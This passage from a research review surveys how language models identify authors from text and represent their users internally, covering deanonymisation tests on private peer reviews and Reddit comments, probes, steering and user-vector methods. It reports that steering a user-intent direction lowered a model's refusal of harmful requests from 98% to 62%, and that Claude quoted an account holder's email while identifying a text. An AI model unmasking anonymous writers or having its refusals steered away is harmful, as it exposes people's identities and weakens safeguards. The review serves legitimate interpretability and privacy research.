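One of Piper's readers tried to repeat the test, but Claude kept guessing Scott Alexander and Matt Yglesias. The reader then noticed that most of the guesses came from a list of favourite writers in the account's settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude named Piper every time.

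In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens got the same result with his own writing, though he calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. He gave Opus 4.7 two new paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly mentioned in public, and it reliably named him. His prompt also said that other copies of Claude had identified him, which implies that the writer is someone Claude could know. But the same prompt without the two paragraphs did not produce his name.

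Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes a weaker replication by its journalist Tom Chivers, who used a passage from his 2019 book. The book may have been in Claude's training data, so Claude could have recognised the passage rather than inferred who wrote it.

Mills has blogged under a real name for over ten years and says in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that current models have no chance of identifying such a writer. Mills thinks they instead name the best-known writer in the person's niche, as Claude did when it mistook a friend's messages for Piper's.

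### A test on 15,000 private reviews

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, mainly using 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their writers' names had ever been public. One co-author, the conference's former programme co-chair, ran this part himself so that no other author saw the reviews. Each model received one review and had to name the writer without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing.

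| Model | Reviewers named correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when the prompt included the conference's public list of reviewers.

The researchers also collected texts published online after 22 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have learned them in pre-training. Fable gave the right username for 31% of Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year and 2% for users with none. Fable also identified the writer of every short story or novel excerpt by people with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of those by people without a profile there.

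Identification depended most on a model's familiarity with the writer. Desai and colleagues gave the models only names and asked them to rate their familiarity with each person from 0 to 3. Fable identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor of which Reddit users it would identify than the users' posting activity was. Piper's friends and Mills fit this pattern.

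In another experiment, Opus 5.5 received only a username and a forum, wrote two comments in that user's style, and then tried to identify the user from each comment. It succeeded at least once for 74 of the 166 users whom it had rated as familiar and had also identified from real comments, but for none of the 149 users who met neither condition. What the model has learned about a writer evidently helps it both imitate and recognise their writing, as expected if both tasks draw on something like p(text | author). However, no human judged the imitations, so they may be caricatures that only the model would recognise.

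### Topic, fame and selective reporting

A model might guess who wrote a text from its subject rather than its style, by naming someone known for writing about that subject. To measure the effect of topic, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers about language processing and asked for two researchers who work on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When Opus read the full text and had to name an author, it was right 76% of the time. The full text adds technical detail and references as well as style, so the last increase isn't due to style alone.

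References can help a model identify a writer. In another set of 1,559 published reviews, Fable named the reviewer 80% of the time when the review cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the time when it did not. The second figure would be higher if fewer of the reviews had been AI-generated, since about half of the whole set seemed to be.

Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. On private reviews contributed by six researchers, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon in identifying the writer fell from about 41% to about 15%. On papers, Opus's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. The models apparently relied mostly on wording to identify reviewers and mostly on content to identify papers' authors, though the rewriting may also have removed telling details from the reviews.

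In Bayes' rule, an author's fame affects the prior, p(author). In the example of the two tenants, Priya was less likely to have written the same note when Tom wrote most of the notes. A model with a strong prior for Piper would name her as the writer of anything that sounded like her, and sometimes of her friends' writing, as Claude did. Fame cannot explain the ICML result. The reviewers wrote four or five reviews each on average, so a model that always named the same famous researcher would almost never have been right.

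The model might instead name the most famous person in each specialism, which is closer to what Mills has in mind. Fable's stated confidence counts against this as a full explanation. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, and only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of 80% or more. If it often mistook unknown specialists for famous ones, it gave those guesses low confidence.

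Another of Piper's readers suggested a more specific prior. Piper had played this guessing game with earlier models, and if records of those games were in Opus 4.7's training data, the request to guess an author could itself have made Claude more likely to name her. The reader thought this would explain why Claude named her as the author of a friend's messages, and how it recognised an essay from her schooldays. One could test this by giving Claude her exact prompt with texts by similar columnists and counting how often it names her. The idea doesn't explain how Claude identified Stevens, or the results with thousands of conference reviewers.

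Selective reporting is a serious problem for the anecdotes, because people whom a model correctly names are more likely to report it than those who get a wrong answer. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, named after a slang term for this ability, lists several more cases from 2026, under titles such as "Automated Deanonymization Is Here" and "Claude-4.7-Opus Can Truesight Linch". These cases can show that the ability exists, but not how common it is. Desai and colleagues avoided selective reporting by choosing their texts in advance and counting every answer.

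### What a controlled test needs

*Truesight*, a proposal on LessWrong for a benchmark, calls most of the evidence anecdotal and describes how to improve on it. Its author had not yet built the benchmark. The plan is to test the inference of traits separately from the identification of authors, and to include several controls:

- Mask the names of people, places and organisations, and standardise punctuation and capitals.
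- Use new texts by recruited writers who are not in the training data, as well as texts by public authors, to separate inference from memory.
- Have the model choose from fixed options, or read off its probabilities for them, so that reluctance to answer doesn't look like ignorance.
- Compare the model with people and with older statistical methods that count function words and punctuation.

The test by Desai and colleagues has some of these features, since they used private or new texts and rewrote some of them, but they did not hold the topic fixed. A stricter test would check whether a model can tell apart several specialists who review the same kind of paper, with their references removed. A model that has never encountered these people would need a sample of each one's writing, as in the method of Hu and colleagues. This would measure how well the model infers an author from text without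 relying on the author's fame.

The model must also have no other way to learn the writer's name. Desai and colleagues mostly used the API because, in an early run through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude had quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text by that person. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) used two open models on local machines with no internet connection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) gave models web search and pools of candidates. This set-up is suited to measuring the danger to anonymous users, but it cannot isolate what a model infers from the text.

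### Why base models may do better

Naming an author is close to what a base model does in training, because web pages often print the writer's name after a comment or an article, and the model has to predict it. Hu and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of four Llama models on film reviews and blog posts. The base version was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 16 percentage points. Each figure comes from only 100 trials, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance.

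Chat training could cause this difference, because it shifts a model's probabilities away from what people write and usually doesn't train it further to predict users' words.

How researchers tested the model made a larger difference. The chat version of Llama-3-70B identified 79% of the film reviewers when Hu and colleagues used its probabilities, but only 31% when they asked it in words. The two tasks weren't equally hard, since the question came with samples from all ten candidates in one long prompt. Still, a chat model's answers can be much less accurate than identifications based on its probabilities.

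Reluctance may explain some of that shortfall. Stevens found that Claude often resists naming people because it is concerned about their privacy and firmly believes it can't. Desai and colleagues got no answer from Fable on 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's coding tool, compared with 14 through the API. Chat training might also explain why GPT-3.5 did poorly on sexual orientation, since developers train models to avoid stereotypes about it.

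Chat models have their own advantage because they can reason before they answer. For Reddit users whom Fable rated as only a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. For those it rated as very familiar, accuracy was close to 90% at every setting. Desai and colleagues tested no base models, so it remains open whether a current base model would beat a chat model that has time to reason.

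## Whether models hold an internal representation of the user

A chat model may infer its user's age, income or level of education without showing this in its answers, so researchers have looked in its activations. To establish that the model has an internal representation of the user, they need evidence from probes that its activations carry information about the user, and evidence from steering that this information affects its answers.

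### Probes for age, gender, education and status

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tried both methods on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status, which produced 2,900 to 4,500 conversations for each trait. They trained two sets of linear probes on Llama's activations. The reading probes used the activations after an added prompt about the user, and identified the trait with 94% to 98% accuracy. The control probes used the activations at the end of the user's own message. They were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%, but steering with them succeeded in 93% to 100% of tests.

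Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard beside the chat that shows what the model has inferred about the user and lets the user change it. In tests with real users, these inferences were correct 78% of the time after six turns of conversation.

The probes might simply have detected telltale words. Chen and colleagues argued that they had not, because the probes were more accurate in deeper layers, where the model has processed the text further. But each layer also adds information from earlier tokens to a token's representation, so a probe at the end of a message would do better in deeper layers even if the representation only recorded which words had appeared.

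### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to measure how much of a probe's success the words alone could explain. Garg compares each probe score with two others. The floor is the best score that anyone could get from some simple description of the input, such as a count of its words and phrases. The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. If T is the quantity that the probe predicts, O the simple description and I the full input, then

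floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T) is the variance of T, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains for someone who knows O. Suppose that users' ages have a variance of 200, that knowing the word counts reduces it to 50, and that knowing everything in the text reduces it to 20. The floor is then 0.75 and the ceiling 0.90. The headroom is the gap of 0.15 between them, where a probe's score can show that a model has inferred more than the word counts reveal. A probe that scores 0.84 has recovered (0.84 − 0.75)/0.15, or 60%, of the headroom.

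Headroom is the gap between how well word counts predict age and how well any method could predict it from the same messages. It disappears if every pensioner in the data mentions a pension, because word counts then reveal age as well as anything could. It also disappears if the messages contain no sign of age, because no method can then do better than word counts.

For traits such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance. To estimate the floor for Chen and colleagues' probes, Garg trained a simple classifier on the same conversations without a language model, using only single words, pairs of words and short strings of letters.

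| Trait | Always guessing the most common answer | Published reading probe | Floor, whole conversation | Floor, user's turns only | Floor, trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

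All four reading probes scored within the floor's margin of error, and all four control probes scored below it. The classifier did as well on the user's turns alone as on the whole conversation, so the words that gave the users away were in the invented users' own turns. The drop in the last column suggests that some of the clues were habits of the model playing the user. That harder test leaves more room for a probe to beat the floor, but no probe scores have been published for it.

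The same method supports some other claims about what models represent. Earlier researchers had found that probes on Llama-2 could recover the coordinates of places around the world from their names. Spelling alone gives a floor of 0.61, and the probe on the largest model scored 0.91, about 77% of the way from that floor to a perfect score. In Othello, the result depended on what the probe had to predict. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty scored 0.74, below the 0.80 that Garg got from a record of who had placed each disc, ignoring later flips. A linear probe for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move scored 0.99, against a floor of 0.81. A failed probe may therefore mean that researchers looked for the wrong variable.

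Garg concludes that the accuracies Chen and colleagues published cannot establish that Llama has a user model, but also do not show that it lacks one. A probe could score this well if the activations held only a rough record of the user's vocabulary, just as two switches could match the probe in Andreas's encyclopedia experiment. Garg does not object to Llama's reliance on words, since any inference about a writer has to start from the text.

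Garg suggests that a better test would use conversations whose wording does not reveal the trait. They would still have to contain some evidence of it. Suppose a tenant writes that the boiler is so old that the gas board must have fitted it while the tenant was living there. Someone who knows that Britain's gas boards disappeared in 1973 can tell that the tenant is no longer young. A classifier that has never seen the phrase "gas board" cannot, so a probe that got the age right would show that some of the knowledge came from the model.

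### A Rolls-Royce and its owner

In the talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), two of Chen's co-authors, had already asked whether chatbots contain "a world model or a word model". Their probe for socioeconomic status rated someone who wrote "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy. They then gave the model sentences of the form "I have a Kia car" and "George told me his friend has a Kia car", and varied the brand from Kia to Rolls-Royce. If the probe only detected expensive words, the brand should matter equally whether the user or someone else owned the car. They concluded that the probe reflected more than word associations.

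This design is a better response to Garg's objection than accuracy on the invented conversations. A linear classifier based on words and pairs of words adds up a fixed weight for each one. Replacing "Kia" with "Rolls-Royce" therefore changes its score by the same amount in both sentences, so the classifier cannot learn that the brand matters only when the user owns the car. But the test is very small, with one kind of possession and a few sentence patterns.

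Garg's method measures only how well probes predict, so it does not show whether Llama uses the directions the probes found. The steering results of Chen and colleagues suggest that it does, but they do not establish what the directions represent. A direction learned from invented wealthy users could represent the user's wealth, or the presence of luxury goods and expensive holidays in the conversation. Steering the model along it would make it recommend more expensive things in either case. To tell these apart, researchers need conversations where the words are associated with a trait the user does not have, as in the sentence about George's friend.

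### A user vector trained on the model's own answers

A model can also be wrong about its user. If Llama takes a retired engineer for a student, a probe trained on the engineer's real age will count as a failure even if it reads Llama's activations perfectly. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore trained on what a model answers about its users, whether or not the answers are true. They used about 27,000 real conversations with chatbots and 31,000 adversarial prompts, which attempt to get harmful answers. The method has four steps:

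1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including income, political orientation and whether the user means harm. The researchers average its probabilities over at least four versions of each question, with different wording and the options in a different order. They call the resulting probabilities, b, the model's belief.
2. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the conversation without any question. A matrix A compresses its 4,096 activations at the last token, in one chosen layer, into a user vector of 128 numbers: v = Ah.
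3. Another copy, the student, sees a question about the user but not the conversation. A second matrix B adds the user vector to its activations: h′ = h + Bv.
4. Training changes only A and B, so that the student's answer probabilities, b̂, come closer to b. The loss is the average of Σ b ln(b/b̂), the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose that after the message about the boiler the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to low, middle and high income. If the student's probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the loss is 0.6 ln 3 + 0.3 ln 0.6 + 0.1 ln(1/3) ≈ 0.40. The student can reduce this loss only through the user vector, because it receives no other information about the conversation.

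For Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the user vector recovered the model's preferred answers with 77% accuracy, compared with 80% for the full activations and 41% for random vectors. The compression therefore lost little of the information that a linear probe could recover.

Holmov and colleagues then tried to change the model's answers. To change its representation of a user from male to female, for example, they added the difference between the two groups' average user vectors to the model's activations through B. For comparison, they did the same with the difference in raw activations and with random vectors. The table gives the share of answers about the chosen attribute that changed, at the best strength for each method.

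| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Part of the user vector's advantage comes from its training. Training adjusted B specifically to control answers to these multiple-choice questions, and the steering test used the same kind of question. The raw activations were not adjusted for this task. Replacing B with a random matrix of the same kind weakened the effect for 85 of the 86 pairs of values in Llama, which confirms that B had learned where in the activations to write. The comparison shows that the method is effective at changing answers, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the same information in ordinary conversation.

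When the researchers steered one attribute in Llama, an average of 37% of the answers about the other 12 also changed. Some of these changes could be correct, since a user with a high income is more likely to have gone to university. But if steering toward high income also made the model more likely to call the user angry, it would have directly affected more than the model's estimate of income. The 37% average does not distinguish between these cases.

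### Whether the user vector meets the floor objection

The conversations are a clear improvement, since most of the users in them weren't told to display a trait. But Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with random vectors, not with a classifier trained on the words of the conversations. If Llama tends to answer "low income" whenever a user mentions debt, such a classifier could predict many of Llama's answers too. Without that comparison, the 77% has the same weakness as the scores of Chen and colleagues.

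Another experiment shows that invented clues can be misleading. The researchers added statements such as "I don't have much money" to 100 ordinary requests and trained probes to read the stated attribute from the activations. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines how many cases of an answer a probe finds with how often it is right when it gives that answer. They averaged the score so that rare answers counted as much as common ones. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new requests with stated attributes, but only 0.39 to 0.43 when predicting the model's answers about users in natural conversations. Chance was 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on requests with stated attributes.

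Holmov and colleagues suggest that a model represents users differently depending on whether they state a trait or the model has to infer it. At least part of the drop in accuracy on natural conversations has a simpler explanation. Each attribute value had only four possible statements, and the researchers split the training and test data by request, so the same statements could appear in both. A probe could get a nearly perfect score by recognising those phrases, but this would not help it on natural conversations. Either way, high accuracy with planted statements is weak evidence of what a model infers about people who have not described themselves.

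The steering results are harder to explain by word counts, because the student answers without seeing any of the user's words. A short list of numbers, taken from the conversation before any question is asked, can shift its answers about the user. But these numbers could encode the conversation's subject and tone instead of facts about the person. The student is a capable language model, so it could infer a low income from a signal that the user asks about debt.

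### Does the question reveal a belief or create one?

When a tenant's prompt about a broken boiler doesn't mention politics, a model asked whether the tenant is left, right or centre must still assign probabilities to those options. The result looks like a belief about the tenant, whether or not the model had represented the tenant's politics before the question. Holmov and colleagues accept that the model's answers may depend on how they ask.

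Their checks are partly reassuring. On average, the models failed to choose an option less than 5% of the time. Across different wordings and orders, 72% to 78% of answers matched the most common answer for that user and attribute. For the question about harmful intent, 92% to 95% did. With two options and four versions of the question, a model answering at random would average 69% on this measure, and less with more options. The overall averages are therefore better than chance, but many answers could still be unstable.

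Some of the answers probably come from the model's priors about users in general. Llama classed 94% of users as university-educated. Each model's probes decoded the average user vector as a middle-income European man with no political leaning, although confidence was high only for the absence of harmful intent. These priors may be reasonable guesses about people who use chatbots, but they give no information about a particular user.

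Behaviour that does not involve a question about the user would be stronger evidence. Holmov and colleagues steered Llama's representation of the user's intent from "adversarial" towards "benign" while it responded to harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%. Random vectors and steering the user's gender each reduced it only to 87%. The direction for intent therefore affects refusals as well as multiple-choice answers.

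The direction for the user's intent may instead represent how dangerous a request sounds, because the training data paired hostile users with harmful requests. The directions for intent, hostility, trust in AI and tolerance of AI errors were also almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means an identical direction. If so, pushing the intent direction towards "benign" would make the request seem safer without changing the model's view of the person. Comparing the same request from a locksmith and a burglar would help to separate these explanations.

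In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce infer what a model assumes about a user from its replies to questions whose answers depend on the user, rather than asking it directly. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model recommends an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. They call such an assumption a revealed belief. A separate language model reads several replies and judges what each one implies about the user.

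Indirect questions can also create the beliefs they are meant to reveal. Choi and colleagues tried them on PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. When they prompted Llama to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female. They found only two prompts that worked acceptably for gender, which requested an imaginary Wikipedia biography box and an imaginary obituary. They found none for the larger 70-billion-weight Llama, or for any other attribute. In real conversations, the wording of a question can influence the revealed belief more than the conversation does.

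### Reading the user model in plain language

A linear probe can detect only one trait, which researchers have to choose in advance. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Choi and colleagues adapted the method to answer questions about the user. Their decoder, the model that answers the questions, starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives that model's activations in place of ordinary words, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

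To train the decoder, the researchers wrote messages to the model that revealed one of 80 user attributes, paired them with requests whose answers should depend on that attribute, and kept the pairs where the model's reply showed that it had used the information. This left about 79,000 examples for the smaller Llama and 110,000 for the larger one. In one example, the message said that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asked how many calories to eat. The decoder received only activations from the user's question, so it could not read the attribute directly from the message that revealed it. Because the model had been told each attribute, these examples teach the decoder to find stated facts about a user that the model has retained, rather than facts it has inferred.

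The PRISM conversations are the better test of inference. On these, the decoder for the smaller Llama gave the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders did. For the larger Llama, the decoder was right about the actual gender 47% of the time and direct questions at most 26%. A coin toss would be right for half of all men and women, so 47% is a weak result, but the comparison shows that direct questions can be a poor measure when a model is reluctant to guess.

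A decoder that is itself a language model might recover the gist of the conversation from the activations and infer the user's gender itself, even if the model under study never did. The decoder's answers match Llama's beliefs more closely than they match the truth, but that doesn't rule this out. The decoder began as a copy of Llama, so its own guesses would share Llama's stereotypes and could match Llama's beliefs for that reason.

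Interventions provide a better check. Choi and colleagues found small sets of neurons, the network's individual units, that affected which country the smaller Llama assigned to a user: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They strengthened each set while the model read a message that suggested a different country. The decoder's answer shifted towards the new country along with the model's, although the decoder had not been trained on such interventions. A decoder relying only on the gist of the message should have stayed with the original country. The tests used invented users with stereotyped clues, such as a breakfast of kimchi stew, so they examine how the model stores a nationality rather than how well it infers one.

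Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, add a step that makes the decoder's answers easier to check. An encoder first reduces the activations at each token to 16 active entries from a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, and the decoder receives only these. They first trained both parts on web text, with the encoder compressing a model's activations over 16 tokens and the decoder predicting the next 16 tokens. They then trained the decoder on questions about 78 of the 80 user attributes and tested it on the remaining two, gender and age. Once the web-text training had used 36 million tokens, the decoder did about as well as one with access to all the activations.

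The encoder never sees the question, so a question about gender cannot influence which concepts it selects. In one example, a hidden instruction stated that the user was a woman, and she then asked for help with brain fog. Several of the concepts active during her request concerned gender or words such as "her" and "girl", which is evidence that the information was present before anyone asked about it. In the matching example with a male user, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which a person checking the list could easily overlook. The hidden instructions revealed the user's gender in both cases, so the examples don't show whether the same concepts would appear if the model had to infer gender from the user's style alone.

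### A direction for "I wrote this"

Recognizing its own writing is a simpler author inference for a model, because there are only two possible answers and researchers know the right one. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, tested this on summaries and continuations of human texts. When shown one text at a time, the chat model gave its own text a higher likelihood of being its own than the human text in 52% to 66% of comparisons, significantly above chance in three of four collections. The base model was at chance in all four. The chat model's success did not depend on how predictable it found each text, although predictability would have been a useful clue.

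The researchers took 290 pairs of texts, one by Llama and one by a person, that Llama had judged correctly with high confidence. They computed a vector from the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups, then removed any part that merely favoured an answer such as "A", "Yes" or "I". Adding the vector at about the middle of the network just before Llama answered made it claim every text as its own, and subtracting the vector made it deny writing any of them. When asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the unsteered model suggested a journalist, while the model with the vector added answered "I think that I wrote this!"

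Such a strong effect could come from making the model more likely to agree, so Ackerman and Panickssery tried the vector on an unrelated yes-or-no task. In the layer where the vector had worked best, adding it had no effect on this task, and subtracting it had only a modest one. Removing the vector altogether cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, which suggests that Llama uses this direction even without steering.

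The researchers also added the vector to the activations for the text's own tokens, leaving the activations for the answer alone. Llama became more likely to say it had written the text, and the researchers could also change which of two texts it chose. This result is clearer than most of those on users, because the change affected how the model represented the text's origin without directly steering its answer. But removing the vector from a single text made Llama less sure of the correct answer in only 56% to 58% of trials, so the model evidently has other ways of recognising its style.

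The texts that activated the vector most strongly were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. Llama may therefore recognise the typical style of a chat assistant and treat it as its own, which would explain why it struggled to tell its writing from that of other chat models once the texts were the same length. Llama could then give a user who pasted in a friendly email written by ChatGPT the same internal label it gives itself. The vector also separates only "mine" from "not mine", so it doesn't indicate which person wrote a text that Llama did not.

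## How the inferred user changes the answer

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, use the term "implicit personalisation" for when a model infers a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailors its response to fit. Both steps are necessary, because a chat model can hold information about its user without using it, or treat users differently without having inferred anything about them. Most experiments vary the cues and measure the response, so what happens in between is open to dispute.

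### From a playground game to a list of films

Someone tells a chatbot about a game that everyone plays at break time, and a few messages later asks for five films. If 5% of users are children, and a child is 20 times as likely as an adult to write such a message, the probability that this user is a child is

(0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.51.

A model that infers the user is a child should include some children's films in its list. But it could produce the same list without estimating the user's age, because words about playgrounds often appear near the titles of films about schools and children and can make those titles more likely. A model that relied only on this association would give the same films to a child and to a teacher who described the same game while on break duty.

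Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, traced how cues about the user change the answer in five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They had GPT-4o write matched conversations, 50 for each of nine groups defined by race, gender or age. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a cue associated with the group, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, but never named the group. The neutral version covered the same topics without the cues. Both versions ended with the same request for five films.

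The researchers measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed between the two versions, and what share of the films GPT-4o classified as associated with the group. The recommendations changed significantly on at least one of these measures in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and group. Cues for Black users and for children changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues for White users changed them in none.

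To look for the middle step, Yan and colleagues compared the activations at the end of the request in the two versions:

s = ‖h_cue − h_neutral‖ / ‖h_request‖,

where h_request is the activation when the model reads the request alone. Conversations with a larger s also tended to have a larger change in the films. The correlation reached 0.87 in one case, and for the child cues it ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model and the measure. However, s gives only the size of the internal change. It would be large for the teacher too if talk of playgrounds had moved the activations.

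Yan and colleagues then averaged the differences for a group of cues into a direction v, scaled to length 1, and changed the activations during the reply:

h′ = h − αv(v·h).

With α = 1, this removes the component of h along v. With α = 5, the strongest setting, it reverses that component and makes it four times as large. At that setting, in conversations with cues for both race and age, the share of race-associated films in Qwen3-8B's lists fell by 0.128, or about two-thirds of a film per list. Using a random direction instead of v had almost no effect. Judged by the films' plots, the intervention was up to 9.2 times as effective in Qwen3-8B as a prompt to ignore demographics, and in Mistral-7B the prompt sometimes strengthened the cue's influence. The direction clearly affects the films, but reversing a signal shows less about its normal role than only removing it would.

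The researchers point out that the cues have their own subject matter, and that the study's design cannot separate the effect of that subject matter from the effect of a more abstract representation of the user, so they don't claim that the models first infer who the user is.

Other methods provide evidence about the separate steps. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a system in which one copy of Claude describes activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from that description. Some descriptions mention traits of the user, such as gender, so the activations apparently contain this information, though the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. For the last step, Holmov and colleagues give an example in which changing a model's representation of the user's income from middle to low makes its travel suggestions cheaper. Their experiment on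 refusals suggested that a model's estimate of the user's intent can also affect whether it helps at all.

### When a stereotype overrides what the user said

If a user has stated their gender or race, later cues should not change a model's inference about it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether they do, using 14,000 templated conversations. The simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating a group, and then asked for advice in six messages. Each message mentioned a food, drink, hobby or character trait, such as miso soup or clothing design, that was either neutral or stereotypically associated with a group. The researchers then applied linear probes to the activations of three open models. They had trained the probes on introductions that either stated a group or gave no information.

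When users had not stated their race, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B classified 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, compared with 7.4% of those with neutral interests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When users asked directly "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. The stereotyped content had more effect on answers to indirect requests. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, for example, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival of their own culture, with Korean street food and K-pop.

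Stereotypes had less influence when users stated their group, but the influence did not always disappear. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender to up to 38.6% of users who had stated theirs. In Gemma, stereotypes about another gender also made answers to indirect questions mention that gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

A probe that responds to miso soup may have detected Japanese food rather than the model's belief about the user. It is harder to explain the results this way when the inferred identity conflicts with the one the user stated and changes an answer about them. Gemma sometimes wrote as if users belonged to a different group from the one they had stated earlier in the conversation. Steering the models towards the stated group mostly corrected this. When users had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" often increased mentions of the stereotyped group.

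### Different cues for the same group

If a model infers a user's group and acts on it, its answers should be much the same however it learned the group. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with up to 72 billion weights. They conveyed a user's age, gender or race in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system's instructions or the user's message, and two used a past conversation, written by either a person or a language model. The models then answered 1,666 questions about topics such as salaries, medical symptoms and personal disputes, giving more than 10 million responses in total.

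The eight sets of questions and three traits gave 24 comparisons for each cue. Groups differed significantly in only one comparison when the cue was a name in the system's instructions, in nine when it was real past conversations, and in 20 when the user stated the trait explicitly. Another cue produced exactly the same differences as the real conversations in only two of those nine cases. When users stated their race, the usual ordering of Black and White users reversed for judgements of personal disputes and for political writing.

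Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, but only when the users stated their age. Weeber and colleagues conclude that the models do not appear to connect a name or a past conversation with their representation of a group the user states explicitly. They suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a request for personalisation. That would itself be an inference about why the user made the statement, and often a good one, since people who mention their age before asking about salary usually think it matters.

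Real conversations give the sceptic's explanation more support. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of about 34,500 conversations whose users had described themselves in surveys. Where three models' salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571, although two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. On the yes-or-no questions, the models answered at most 2.5 out of 50 differently for the most distinct groups.

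The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. To see how topic can stand in for age, suppose that 40% of younger users and 20% of older ones have been discussing a job search, and that this topic raises the recommended salary by $2,000. The average recommendation will then be $400 higher for younger users, even if the model has no information about anyone's age.

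The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to infer seven traits from the conversations in PRISM. It beat the strategy of always guessing the most common answer on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. For education it scored 33%, compared with 60% for the constant guess. The task may underestimate what models can infer in ordinary use, because most PRISM participants had been told to discuss a controversial subject or their values, and Kimi's reasoning mode was off. Even so, the experiment makes it unlikely that accurate inferences about users' demographics explain much of the variation in advice. The large effects in constructed conversations come from putting several stereotypes into a few messages, which real users seldom do.

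### Agreement with the user's opinions

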